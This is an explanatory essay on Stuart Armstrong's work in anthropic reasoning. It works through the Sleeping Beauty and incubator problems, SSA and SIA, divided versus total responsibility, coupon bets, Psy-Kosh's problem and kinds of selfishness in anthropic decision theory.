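# Stuart Armstrong's "Anthropics: why probability isn't enough" and the case for anthropic decision theory

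## What problem does the report address?

*Anthropics: why probability isn't enough*, a 2012 technical report by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, concerns puzzles about people who may have copies, or who may have forgotten an earlier moment just like the present one. Armstrong argues that such a person could find the right probability and still not know what to do, because the right decision also depends on whether the copies' decisions are linked and whether the copies care about each other.

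Puzzles of this kind belong to anthropic reasoning, which starts from the fact of one's own existence. Some of this reasoning is uncontroversial. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong 2017), a paper on the same problems, begins with the observation that nobody can have been born on a planet unable to support life. Anyone alive is also certain to have had parents. But Armstrong also asks a less straightforward question, which is what probability a person should give to having siblings.

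Philosophers disagree about how to calculate anthropic probabilities, which are the probabilities people arrive at after taking their own existence into account. Suppose half the families in a town have one child and half have three. Three of every four children have siblings, so a child who knows only this should put the probability of having siblings at 3/4. Now suppose instead that there is only one couple, and that they tossed a coin to decide between having one child and three. A child of theirs who knows only about the coin could say 1/2, because the coin was fair, or 3/4, because three of the four children who might have existed would have had siblings. An outside observer would say 1/2, which is the non-anthropic probability.

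### Sleeping Beauty and the incubator

The standard case for this disagreement is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Armstrong takes from a 2000 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday morning and put her back to sleep that evening. If the coin landed heads, they never wake her again. If it landed tails, they give her a potion that erases her memory of Monday, wake her on Tuesday, and then leave her to sleep for ever. They don't tell her the day either time they wake her, but she knows the whole plan in advance. When she wakes, she could be in any of three situations (Monday after heads, Monday after tails, Tuesday after tails), and she can't tell which from anything she sees or remembers. The problem is what probability she should then give to heads.

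The incubator version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). A machine creates one person if a coin lands heads and two, in separate, identical rooms, if it lands tails. The arithmetic is the same as before, with rooms in place of days, but the occupants don't exist before the experiment, so they can't start with a probability of 1/2 or decide in advance how to act. The incubator version also makes it easier to see an assumption in the original story. Most readers assume that Beauty on Monday wishes Beauty on Tuesday well, since they are the same woman, but two strangers in two rooms might not care about each other at all.

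### Two rules for the probability

One answer to the question is 1/2, and philosophers call its defenders halfers. They argue that Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up whichever way the coin fell, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking and has no reason to change her mind. The general rule behind this answer is the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Under SSA, an observer keeps the non-anthropic probability of each world she could be in, then treats herself as a random draw, within that world, from a set of observers called her reference class. For Sleeping Beauty, Armstrong takes this class to be all the Beauties who wake in the experiment.

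Heads and tails each keep their probability of 1/2. If the coin landed heads, today must be Monday, so the combination of heads and Monday has probability 1/2. If it landed tails, today is equally likely to be Monday or Tuesday, so tails and Monday has probability 1/4, as does tails and Tuesday. The probability that today is Monday is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

Thirders answer 1/3, using the self-indication assumption (SIA). Under SIA, an observer reasons as if she were randomly selected from all the observers she might be, across all possible worlds. Beauty might be any of three observers. Each is in a world with a non-anthropic probability of 1/2, so the three have equal weight and each gets a probability of 1/3. One of them is in the heads world and two are awake on Monday, so the probability of heads is 1/3 and the probability of Monday is 2/3. Armstrong illustrates this with parallel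 universes. If the coin lands heads in half the universes and tails in the other half, a third of all Beauty's awakenings take place in universes where it landed heads.

| Beauty's situation on waking | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, after heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Monday, after tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tuesday, after tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The equal thirds depend on the coin being fair. In general, the SIA probability of a world is proportional to its non-anthropic probability multiplied by the number of observers in it that you might be. If the coin landed heads two times in three, the weights would be 2/3 × 1 for heads and 1/3 × 2 for tails. These are equal, so a thirder would give heads a probability of 1/2.

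Both rules have consequences that seem wrong. Suppose an experimenter tells Beauty it is Monday. She strikes out the last row of the table and rescales the rest. A thirder now gives heads 1/2, which seems right, but a halfer divides 1/2 by 3/4 and gives heads 2/3, which seems wrong. The halfer's answer looks worse still because the experimenters could have put off the toss until Monday evening without changing anything that had happened so far, and Beauty would then be giving odds of two to one on a fair coin that nobody had yet tossed. But many people find it just as bad that the thirder moves from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday because of an awakening she fully expected. Armstrong describes the debate as a clash of three intuitions: that heads has probability 1/2 on waking, that it has probability 1/2 once Beauty learns it is Monday, and that she should update in the ordinary way. No one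 can keep all three. Halfers give up the second, thirders give up the first, and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern has given an argument for rejecting the third.

Repeating the experiment does not settle whether Beauty should assign heads a probability of a third or a half. In a thousand runs with five hundred heads, Beauty wakes fifteen hundred times, and five hundred of those awakenings follow heads. The proportion of heads is a third if one counts awakenings and a half if one counts runs, and choosing which to count requires settling the original dispute.

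SSA has a further difficulty of its own in the reference class. Take the incubator and add a technician who is present however the coin lands, and suppose that the person in the room counts the technician as someone she might have been. In the heads world one of the two members of the class is in a room, and in the tails world two of the three are. When she finds that she is in a room and not the technician, she has evidence for tails, and her probability of heads falls from 1/2 to 3/7. With *n* technicians it is (*n* + 2)/(3*n* + 4), which for a hundred of them is about 0.336. So the same rule can give nearly any answer between the halfer's and the thirder's, depending on who belongs to the class, and SSA itself contains no instruction about that. SIA escapes the problem. The technicians add possibilities that the person in the room then rules out, and the ratio between the remaining ones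 stays where it was, so that any class wide enough to include everyone she might be gives 1/3. (Readers who go on to Bostrom's book should know that the names differ there. What Armstrong and most later writers call SIA is what Bostrom calls the combination of SIA with SSA.)

### From a probability to a choice

In everyday decisions, a person who knows how likely each outcome is and how much she values it can work out what to do. We can also infer her probabilities from her decisions. For example, if we know how much she values money, we can roughly estimate how likely she thinks rain is from the price she will pay for a ticket worth £1 if it rains.

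Suppose an experimenter offers Beauty, each time she wakes, a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If it did, she will get the offer twice. Since she has the same mind and the same information on both days, she can be almost certain that she will answer the same way both times. When she decides how to answer, may she take into account her answer at the other awakening?

The two main theories of rational choice disagree about whether Beauty should count the other day's ticket when she decides whether to buy one today. In causal decision theory (CDT), one chooses the act with the best causal effects. Buying a ticket today does not cause a purchase on the other day, because Beauty has no memory that could carry her choice from Monday to Tuesday, so she should ignore the other ticket. In evidential decision theory (EDT), one chooses the act that would be the best news about how things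 will turn out. Buying today is excellent evidence that she also buys on the other day, if there is one, so she should count both tickets.

Deciding that heads has probability 1/3 or 1/2 therefore does not tell Beauty how much to pay. She also has to decide whether to take the other awakening's choice into account and, if so, how much of the joint result to credit to herself. Either way, she has to know whether she values money that goes to the other Beauty, and none of these questions is about the coin. Armstrong also points out in the 2017 paper that an observer who sees what Beauty buys cannot work out from it either her rule for probabilities or her decision theory on its own.

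The 2012 report addresses a gap in the literature, which had focused mostly on choosing between probabilities of 1/2 and 1/3, as though the choice of action would then follow.

### The report and Armstrong's other paper

The report is the institute's Technical Report 2012-2, pages 1 to 10. In the abstract, Armstrong objects that the current treatment of anthropic problems "over-emphasises the importance of anthropic probabilities" and ignores other relevant factors, such as whether the copies regard themselves as acting in a linked fashion and whether they are altruistic towards each other. He concludes that decisions, not probabilities, are the basic objects of interest in these problems. He words his objection fairly mildly, saying that anthropic probabilities get too much weight but not that they are meaningless or unnecessary.

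Records give different dates for the report. One library catalogue, in a record with an Oxford identifier, lists it as Armstrong (2016), *Anthropics*, without explaining the later year. That date is probably best ignored, since the Future of Humanity Institute's publications list gives 2012, which matches the report's own number. The institute's *Archived Papers*, a page that preserves its output, describes a technical report as a paper too brief, too technical or too far from mainstream interest to warrant publication in a journal.

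Readers can easily confuse the report with Armstrong's longer paper on anthropic decision theory, a rule for choosing in these problems without anthropic probabilities. The longer paper came first. Its first version appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 28 October 2011, and four days later Armstrong (2011) described it as "near-final" in *Anthropic decision theory I*, the opening post of a series for an online forum. The report followed in 2012, so it cannot be the draft from which the theory developed. An early text of the longer paper already contains a short passage on how copies might share responsibility for a joint decision.

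"Near-final" turned out to be optimistic. Armstrong revised the paper heavily, and the new version appeared in September 2017, both on arXiv and as the institute's Technical Report 2017-1. Oxford's repository record for *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017) has 1 September as the day of publication. (The institute's publications list also has an entry for the same title in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2013, which is hard to square with its reappearance four years later as a technical report.)

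In the revision, Armstrong cites the 2012 report for the claim that agents using SSA and agents using SIA can end up always making the same decision even though they calculate different probabilities. He cites it again a few pages later for the remark that Beauty's decision also depends on how much responsibility she bears for what she and her copies do together.

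## How can agents with different probabilities make the same decisions?

As Armstrong claimed, an SIA agent and an SSA agent can assign different probabilities to the coin landing heads and still always make the same decisions. Beauty's decision depends on both her probability and how much of the joint result she credits to herself, so a difference in one can cancel out a difference in the other.

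In an online discussion in 2014, Armstrong restated the claim using two terms from his earlier work. An agent who takes total responsibility counts the joint result of all the copies' decisions as the result of her own choice. An agent who takes divided responsibility counts only her share of it, usually the total divided by the number of agents deciding together. Both terms apply to linked decisions, which cannot vary independently, such as Beauty's decisions at her two awakenings. Armstrong claimed that SIA with divided responsibility always leads to the same decision as SSA with total responsibility.

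### The coupon bet

The ticket that pays £1 on tails, which Armstrong calls a coupon in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, shows how this works. Each time Beauty wakes, she can buy one at a price of £*x*. To keep disagreements about values out of the problem, suppose that all her gains and losses go to a single cause, which she cares about equally at every awakening, and that each extra pound does the cause as much good as the last. (Armstrong's examples of such causes include making more paperclips and awaiting the Messiah.)

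Suppose Beauty buys every time she wakes. After heads, she buys once and the cause loses *x*. After tails, she buys twice and the cause gains 2(1 − *x*). If she takes total responsibility, she uses these amounts in her calculation. If she takes divided responsibility, she halves the tails amount to 1 − *x*, because two awakenings produced it, and keeps the heads amount unchanged.

A thirder who divides responsibility expects a gain of 1/3 × (−*x*) + 2/3 × (1 − *x*), which comes to 2/3 − *x*. A halfer who takes total responsibility expects 1/2 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × 2(1 − *x*), which comes to 1 − 3*x*/2. Both are positive when the price *x* is below £2/3 and negative above it, so the two agents buy and refuse at the same prices. The same method gives prices for the other two combinations.

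| Agent | Expected gain from buying | Highest acceptable price |
|---|---|---|
| SIA, divided responsibility | 2/3 − *x* | £2/3 |
| SSA, total responsibility | 1 − 3*x*/2 | £2/3 |
| SIA, total responsibility | 4/3 − 5*x*/3 | £4/5 |
| SSA, divided responsibility | 1/2 − *x* | £1/2 |

We can compare these prices with what Beauty would want on Sunday, before she goes to sleep. Everyone agrees that the probability of tails is then 1/2, and she knows that she will buy twice if the coin lands tails. She would therefore want to buy at any price below £2/3, which is the answer Armstrong reaches in the 2017 paper without using an anthropic probability. The agents in the last two rows depart from this plan. At 75p, a thirder with total responsibility buys, and the cause loses an average of 12.5p per experiment. At 60p, a halfer with divided responsibility refuses, and the cause misses an average gain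 of 10p.

This is because a thirder has already allowed for the extra awakening by making tails twice as probable as heads. If she also counts both coupons, she allows for it twice, while a halfer who divides responsibility never allows for it. The gap widens with more awakenings. If Beauty woke ten times after tails, the two matching agents would both pay up to £10/11, but a thirder with total responsibility would pay up to £100/101 and a halfer with divided responsibility would still pay no more than 50p.

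### Why the match is general

The same cancellation works for any number of worlds and copies. Let *P*(*w*) be the probability that an SSA agent gives to world *w*, let *N*(*w*) be the number of copies in that world, and let *V*(*w*, *a*) be the joint result there if every copy does *a*. An SSA agent with total responsibility gives option *a* the value

Σ *P*(*w*) × *V*(*w*, *a*).

An SIA agent multiplies the weight of each world by its number of copies. To make her probabilities add up to one, she then divides by *M*, the sum of all the *P*(*w*) × *N*(*w*), which is the average number of copies. If she divides responsibility, she also divides each joint result by the number of copies in that world. She therefore gives option *a* the value

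Σ [*P*(*w*) × *N*(*w*) / *M*] × [*V*(*w*, *a*) / *N*(*w*)] = (1/*M*) × Σ *P*(*w*) × *V*(*w*, *a*).

Multiplying by *N*(*w*) and then dividing by it changes nothing, so the only difference is the factor 1/*M*. That factor is the same for every option, so it cannot affect which one is best. In the coupon bet, *M* is 3/2, so the thirder's expected gain is two thirds of the halfer's. At a price of 60p, the halfer expects to gain 10p and the thirder about 6.7p, so both buy.

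The proof depends on several assumptions. It uses *N*(*w*) both for the number of people an SIA agent thinks she might be in that world and for the number among whom she divides the result, so the two must be equal. The SSA agent's reference class must consist of those same people. Beauty's choice must also leave the number of copies unchanged. This fails in the absent-minded driver problem, where a motorist cannot remember whether he has passed the first exit, and whether he reaches the second depends on what he does at the first. *M* can then differ from one option to another. *M* must also be finite, and Armstrong notes in the 2017 paper that SIA breaks down when the expected number of observers is infinite.

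### The parallel with causal and evidential reasoning

Armstrong similarly claims that an agent who combines EDT with SSA will generally make the same decisions as one who combines CDT with SIA. In the coupon bet, an evidential Beauty counts both coupons, so with a halfer's probabilities she will pay up to £2/3. A causal Beauty treats the other purchase decision as settled. Its outcome adds the same amount to the cause whether or not she buys now, so she compares only a loss of *x* with a gain of 1 − *x*. With a thirder's probabilities, she will also pay up to £2/3. If they swap probabilities, the evidential Beauty will pay up to £4/5 and the causal one only up to £1/2.

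The two agree here because each coupon adds a separate amount to the total, so the effect Beauty causes equals her share of the joint result. This doesn't hold for every problem. If a payment depends on all the copies acting alike, no part of it can be attributed to one copy, and a causal decision theorist first has to judge what the others will do. Armstrong's qualification "generally" therefore matters, and in 2014 he described this parallel as more arguable than the one about responsibility.

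Some people also defend a mismatched combination. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* concerns a person who finds EDT convincing in problems without anthropics, finds SIA or a version of SSA convincing in problems without decisions, and then faces problems that involve both. If she combines EDT with SIA, she would pay up to 80p for Beauty's coupon, by the sums above.

### Psy-Kosh's "non-anthropic" problem

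So far the agents have disagreed about both the probability and responsibility. Psy-Kosh, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, devised a problem that involves no copying or amnesia. The probability follows from ordinary evidence, but the answer still depends on responsibility.

Twenty people meet and agree on a strategy. A coin toss then determines whether they draw from a bucket of 18 green marbles and 2 red ones, or from a bucket of 2 green and 18 red. Each person takes one marble and sees only that one. The organiser asks everyone with a green marble whether to accept a deal. If they all say yes, each person with a green marble gains $1 and each person with a red marble loses $3.

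If they all care about the group's total, accepting brings the group $12 with the mostly green bucket (18 − 6) and costs it $52 with the mostly red one (2 − 54). The average is a loss of $20, so they should plan to refuse. But when a person draws a green marble, her probability for the mostly green bucket rises to 90%, and the group's expected gain becomes $5.60 (0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52). She now wants to accept the deal she had planned to refuse, even though she always knew that somebody would draw green.

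The LessWrong thread *solve psykoshs nonanthropic problem* has a simpler version. Ten people who want to help children in Africa go into separate rooms, and the organiser tosses a coin. If it lands heads, one person, chosen at random, becomes a "decider". If it lands tails, nine people do. Each decider says "yea" or "nay" without knowing how many others there are. If all the deciders say "yea", the organiser gives a charity $1,000 after tails but $100 after heads. If they all say "nay", the charity gets $700 either way. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

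When planning in advance, the group should prefer "nay", which pays $700, to "yea", which pays $550 on average. But a person who learns that she is a decider should think tails is 90% likely. If she assumes that the other deciders will answer as she does, "yea" seems to be worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910, so she is tempted to switch.

The $910 depends on total responsibility. One reply in the thread instead divides the donation by the number of deciders. "Yea" is then worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110, and "nay" is worth 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = $140, so she should say "nay." These are the planning figures of $550 and $700 divided by five, the average number of deciders. Dividing also favors the original plan in the marble game, where there are ten green marbles on average and the $5.60 gain becomes a $2 loss.

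A small change to the rules gives the division a literal meaning. In the same reply, the organiser splits the money among the deciders, who each pass their share on to the charity. The $110 and $140 are then the average amounts a decider will pass on. Alternatively, the organiser could pick one decider at random and follow only her answer, which makes no difference if they all answer alike. Each decider's answer then has a 1/9 chance of counting after tails and is certain to count after heads. If she considers only the cases in which her answer counts, the nine-to-one odds in favour of tails become even, and she again compares $550 with $700.

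I think this supports the report's title better than the coupon bet does. Two deciders can agree that tails is 90% likely, care about the same charity and know that their answers are linked, and still choose differently because one divides the result and the other doesn't. The parallel with causal reasoning also fails here. A causal decision theorist who expects any other deciders to say "yea" compares $910 for "yea" with $70 for "nay", and says "yea". If she expects them to say "nay", she compares $10 with $700 and says "nay". She can't work out which to expect from CDT and the 90% probability alone.

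### A counterexample with three rooms

In the 2014 discussion, a commenter called lackofcheese tried to construct a counterexample to the equivalence between SIA with divided responsibility and SSA with total responsibility, using a version of the incubator with two fair coins. If both land heads, the machine creates three Beauties, one each in Rooms 1, 2 and 3. Otherwise it creates one, in Room 1 after heads then tails, Room 2 after tails then heads, or Room 3 after two tails. Every room has a sign that truthfully rules out one of the other two rooms. In Room 1, for example, the sign is equally likely to read "This is not Room 2" or "This is not Room 3".

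Each Beauty chooses between two coupons. The chosen coupon pays a charity, but only if all the Beauties who exist choose the same one. Coupon A pays $12 after two heads and nothing otherwise. Coupon B pays $6 after two heads and $2.40 otherwise. An outsider gives two heads a probability of 1/4, so A is worth $3.00 on average and B is worth $3.30.

A Beauty using SIA gives two heads a probability of 1/2. Given her sign, she is equally likely to be any of four people, two of them in the world with three Beauties and one in each of two worlds with a single Beauty. If she divides responsibility among the three people who choose together after two heads, A is worth 1/2 × 12/3 = $2.00 and B is worth 1/2 × 6/3 + 1/2 × 2.40 = $2.20, so she chooses B.

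A Beauty using SSA could reason that her sign eliminates one of the four equally likely coin results. Two heads is one of the three that remain, so it has a probability of 1/3. With total responsibility, A is worth $4.00 and B is worth $3.60, so she chooses A and the equivalence fails.

One commenter in the discussion objected that the SSA probability should be 1/4. Before reading the sign, a Beauty who counts all the Beauties in her reference class splits the 1/4 for two heads equally among the three rooms, giving 1/12 to each. The sign then rules out one of these three possibilities and also one of the worlds with a single Beauty. This leaves 2/12 for two heads and 1/2 for the other worlds, which are odds of one to three, or a probability of 1/4 for two heads.

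| Agent | Coupon A | Coupon B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA (1/2), divided among three | $2.00 | $2.20 | B |
| SSA (1/3), total responsibility | $4.00 | $3.60 | A |
| SSA (1/4), total responsibility | $3.00 | $3.30 | B |

With a probability of 1/4 the match returns, and the values in the last row are 1.5 times those in the first. The reply attributes the $3.00 and $3.30 to SSA with "divided responsibility", but this must be a mistake, because the calculation doesn't divide anything by three. SSA with divided responsibility would give $1.00 for A and $2.30 for B.

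The difference between 1/3 and 1/4 comes from the reference class. Beauty gets 1/4 if she counts everyone the machine created, and 1/3 if she leaves out anyone in the room that her sign rules out before calculating. lackofcheese defended this narrower class on the grounds that the Beauties hear about the experiment only after opening their eyes, and asked whether SSA's answer therefore depends on the order in which one learns the same information. Armstrong agreed that it does. He called this the old reference class problem, and said it was why he had favoured SIA when he still thought anthropic probabilities were meaningful.

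Armstrong also replied that with a narrower reference class, the share of responsibility would no longer be a third. If we divide by two instead, the SIA agent values A at $3.00 and B at $2.70, and again agrees with the SSA agent who uses 1/3. But now both choose A, which is the worse coupon by the outsider's figures. lackofcheese had another objection, which seems right to me. Three people are making the linked decision, so it is hard to see why only two of them should share responsibility for it.

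Psy-Kosh's problem raises the same difficulty. If an SSA agent's reference class contains all ten people, she gives tails a probability of 90%, takes total responsibility and says "yea". An SIA agent also gives tails 90%, but she divides responsibility among the deciders and says "nay". They agree only if the SSA agent restricts her reference class to deciders, which returns her probability of tails to 1/2. So Armstrong's claim that such agents "always" make the same decision holds only if everyone uses the same group of people throughout, as the proof requires.

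### Is the equivalence trivial?

lackofcheese argued that, once we make that requirement explicit, the result is trivial. The number of copies in a world is exactly what an SIA agent multiplies by and an SSA agent doesn't. If we then allow the SIA agent to divide her utility by the same number, of course she ends up agreeing with the SSA agent. By choosing a suitable multiplier for each world, we could make any two agents agree, provided that neither rules out a world the other thinks possible. lackofcheese also questioned whether responsibility belongs in decision theory at all, since the point of a decision is to achieve one's goals and not to avoid blame.

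Another commenter made a similar complaint using an ordinary coin. If you tell two people different things about the coin and ask what they would pay for a candy bar that they receive only on heads, they will name the same price for some values they might hold. Nobody would conclude from this that the probability of heads doesn't matter. Armstrong replied that anthropic disagreements are different, because an SIA agent and an SSA agent can share all their information without either changing her mind. He added that in ordinary cases we can also work out a person's probabilities from her choices if we already know her utilities. In the coupon bet, we know that both agents want only to help the cause, but we still can't tell the thirder from the halfer by what they buy.

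Armstrong accepted lackofcheese's account of the algebra but denied that dividing responsibility was "just a hack I made up". Suppose ten people have to vote unanimously for a policy that benefits them all. Each could think she was fully responsible for whether the policy passed, or only a tenth responsible. Armstrong finds the second view more intuitive in many ways. We could replace the unanimity rule with one under which each vote brings about a tenth of the policy, and this seems to change nothing if everyone votes the same way.

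The example shows that dividing responsibility is a natural way to think about a joint decision, but not that we ought to divide. When ten people vote on a shared benefit, dividing by ten shrinks the value of voting yes and the value of voting no by the same factor, so it changes no one's vote. Division affects the choice only when the number of voters varies between possible worlds, and then it acts as a weight on each world, as lackofcheese had said. lackofcheese also pointed out that the argument from voting supports dividing by the number of people who vote, whether or not they could mistake themselves for one another, whereas SIA counts the people Beauty might be.

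The charge that the proof is trivial therefore seems fair, but the proof still has a useful consequence. We cannot choose between SIA and SSA by looking at Beauty's bets unless we first settle how she treats joint decisions. Armstrong did not try to save the equivalence in cases where the group of identical agents differs from the group of agents who merely make the same decision. He gave the difference between these two kinds of agents as his reason for preferring anthropic decision theory.

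## How does caring about one's copies change the decision, and what does anthropic decision theory add?

So far Beauty has given her winnings to a cause, so it has not mattered which awakening produced them. Most people would rather keep the money. If Beauty does too, she has to decide how much she cares about a version of herself who shares no memory of the day. It isn't obvious that she would give up a chocolate on Monday to have three on Tuesday.

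This kind of altruism is the second factor that Armstrong calls neglected in the 2012 report. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* he develops a method that accounts for it, and finds that the same coupon is worth £2/3 to some Beauties and £1/2 to others, depending only on whom they care about.

Identical copies can want different things. Two copies who each think "everything to me!" use the same words but disagree about who should get the money. Armstrong compares them to two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries.

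### Three principles

To find the prices without anthropic probabilities, Armstrong uses three principles, presented from most to least intuitive. Under anthropic diachronic consistency, an agent can commit herself to a future decision if her future self remembers the commitment and has the same preferences. People do this by putting money in escrow or making public promises. Someone who couldn't do it could be exploited, since anyone who foresaw the change in her preferences could buy something from her now and sell it back for more later. Because the potion erases only her memories of Monday, Beauty can commit on Sunday to how she will answer at both awakenings, but she can't commit on Monday to what she will do on Tuesday.

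This is enough for the original story when all the Beauties want the same outcome. Beauty works out the best policy on Sunday and sticks to it. In the incubator case, nobody exists beforehand to plan, so Armstrong adds the principle of irrelevant outside details, under which agents who face the same choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, should decide alike however they came to face them. He imagines a Beauty who has also forgotten everything before Monday. If an experimenter offered, for a price, to restore those memories only while she decides about the coupon, it seems she should refuse, because they would be irrelevant to her decision. The people in the incubator can therefore decide as if an original Beauty had planned for them.

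Selfish copies need a third principle, called irrelevant inside details, because the first doesn't cover agents whose preferences differ. Under this principle, agents should make the same decisions in two situations that have the same set-up, the same possible linked decisions, and the same utility for each agent under each of those decisions. A causal decision theorist could object that this tacitly brings in evidential decision theory, since it has her consider only outcomes in which all the copies give the same answer. Armstrong replies that even she would want other people to follow the principle, including her own future copies, so selfish agents could treat it as a deal that benefits them all. But this only gives her a reason to want everyone to accept the deal, and she could still break it when her own turn came.

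### What altruists pay

A total utilitarian wants to maximise the sum of everyone's wellbeing. If the Beauties buy the coupon at £*x*, one person loses *x* after heads and two people gain 1 − *x* each after tails. A cause would lose and gain the same amounts, so she should also pay up to £2/3. She doesn't have to love everyone to reach this price. It is enough that she doesn't mind whether she or her copy gets the chocolate, even if she would never let Cinderella have it. (A complete altruist would also care about the seller's losses and gains, so Armstrong has an unconscious machine offer the bet.)

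An average utilitarian divides the total by the number of people. If she counts only her copies, the gain after tails is 1 − *x* however many of them buy, so the expected gain is 1/2 − *x* and she should pay no more than £1/2. In the original story, this requires treating Monday's Beauty and Tuesday's Beauty as two people. In *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, Armstrong (2011) suggested imagining that Beauty takes her winnings as chocolate, eats it at once, and afterwards values only the pleasure she remembers. After tails, she has eaten twice but remembers eating once.

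Armstrong calls the first price "SIA-like" and the second "SSA-like", because the probability of tails is 2/3 under SIA and 1/2 under SSA. The labels are imprecise, since a halfer who takes total responsibility also pays £2/3.

The highest price an average utilitarian will accept changes if she also cares about people outside the experiment. If there are *n* of them, buying raises average utility by 2(1 − *x*)/(2 + *n*) after tails and lowers it by *x*/(1 + *n*) after heads, so her highest acceptable price is (2*n* + 2)/(3*n* + 4). That is 50p with no outsiders, about 57p with one, and about 66.4p with a hundred. Armstrong describes this as closely analogous to the reference class problem. Here the match is exact, because these prices equal the probabilities of tails that an SSA agent reaches when she adds *n* technicians to her reference class. The arbitrary choice of whom to include may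 be easier to accept in ethics, where people are used to arguing about whose welfare counts. But an average utilitarian still has to explain why a coupon's value should depend on the number of strangers living elsewhere.

### Two kinds of selfishness

In 2011 Armstrong recognised only one kind of selfishness. A selfish Beauty loses *x* after heads and gains 1 − *x* after tails, whichever copy she is. An average utilitarian who counts only copies has the same gains and losses, so by an early form of the third principle both should pay up to £1/2.

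A forum user called Beluga disagreed. In *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, Beluga imagines the incubator with a gnome in each of two cells before the coin toss. After heads a person appears in one cell, and after tails one appears in each. A gnome who doesn't know which cell it is in faces four equally likely combinations of cell and coin. In one of them nobody appears in its cell, and two of the other three involve tails. So if a person does appear, and the gnome wants whatever she wants, it should advise her to pay up to £2/3. This calculation isn't anthropic, because the gnome exists however the coin lands. The human knows nothing that the gnome doesn't, so it is hard to see why a selfish person should ignore the advice.

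Armstrong accepted in 2014 that the argument was sound, but he noticed that it depends on how a selfish person values a world where an identical copy of her exists and she never did. The 2017 paper names the copies Sleeping Beauty and Snow White to separate two attitudes. If Sleeping Beauty is physically selfish, she cares only about Sleeping Beauty, so a world that contains only Snow White does not matter to her. If she is psychologically selfish, she still ignores Snow White when both exist, but when only one exists she cares about that one, because the two have the same mind. A psychologically selfish person would happily use a teleporter that built a copy of her elsewhere and destroyed the original, while a physically selfish person might not.

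The table shows Sleeping Beauty's utility in each world if everyone buys at £*x*. An outsider would assign the three worlds probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

| World | Total utilitarian | Average utilitarian | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists (1/4) | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, only Snow White exists (1/4) | −*x* | −*x* | 0 | −*x* |
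| Tails, both exist (1/2) | 2 − 2*x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| Expected gain | 1 − 3*x*/2 | 1/2 − *x* | 1/2 − 3*x*/4 | 1/2 − *x* |
| Highest acceptable price | £2/3 | £1/2 | £2/3 | £1/2 |

The psychologically selfish agent has the same utility as the average utilitarian in every world, so the third principle applies directly. The physically selfish agent's case is less straightforward. Her expected gain is half the total utilitarian's, which makes no difference to the price, but her utility is not half the total utilitarian's in each world. That ratio holds only after averaging the two heads worlds, which requires her to weigh a world in which she doesn't exist. Armstrong mentions the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose without knowing who they will be, and admits that it may not extend to not knowing whether one exists.

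The factor of a half does matter to someone with mixed motives. An agent who gives equal weight to the total and average utilitarian columns should pay up to 60p. If she replaces the total utilitarian part with physical selfishness, she should pay only up to about 57p, because the gains and losses from that part are now smaller.

We can't tell from ordinary life which kind of selfishness is the real one, because a person normally has one body and one continuous mind, and the two kinds then agree. Armstrong thinks that selfishness is not a stable concept, and that agents who can change their definition of it will have a reason to do so. An example from the discussion of Wei Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* supports him. An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other. Before the copying,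 she would want it to choose the two units, but if it is an egoist like her, it will take the one. So by her own standards she ought to stop being an egoist before she is copied. Wei Dai, who devised a theory closely related to Armstrong's, returned to the conflict in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), as one of several thorny issues that few people had considered.

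The trouble also appears when a selfish agent learns where she is. Wei Dai asked Armstrong what a selfish Beauty in the incubator, who knows that she is in Room 1, should pay for a ticket worth $1 on heads. Armstrong answered that it depends on whether she decides before or after learning her room. Beforehand, she would promise to pay up to $2/3 if she turns out to be in Room 1. If the coin lands tails, she has an even chance of being in Room 2, where the promise costs her nothing, so her expected gain at price *x* is proportional to (1 − *x*) − *x*/2. Once she knows that she is in Room 1, she would certainly lose *x* after tails, and she wants to pay only up to $1/2. Learning her room has changed what she wants as well as what she knows. The $2/3 price also equals the probability of heads that a halfer reaches on learning that it is Monday, which is one of the stranger consequences of SSA.

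### Agents who are not identical

All this applies to agents who are identical and know it. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT) extends it to agents who differ. He imagines a mystical brand that compels anyone who bears it to cooperate with anyone else who does. A causal decision theorist already in an anthropic problem would see no reason to take the brand, since taking it wouldn't cause anyone else to cooperate. But a common ancestor of all the agents would want all of them to have it. No such brand exists, so Armstrong proposes to get the same effect from what the agents believe about each other.

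Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. It is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to decisions that make it true. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If identical players believe that they will choose alike, each sees that cooperating leads to the better joint result, so both cooperate and the belief is self-confirming. If they believe that they will choose differently, each expects to gain by betraying, so both betray and the belief turns out false.

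An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same. Given that linking, she chooses the act with the highest expected utility, using the non-anthropic probabilities of the various worlds. Identical Beauties who follow this rule reach the prices above. ADT also works in some cases with infinitely many observers, where SSA and SIA break down. In *Publication of "Anthropic Decision Theory"*, a short note from 2017, Armstrong calls ADT "basically a piece of UDT applied to anthropic problems". UDT is Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looks best in advance across all possible worlds, whatever she has since observed. Armstrong argues for the smaller theory on the grounds that it generally needs fewer and more natural assumptions.

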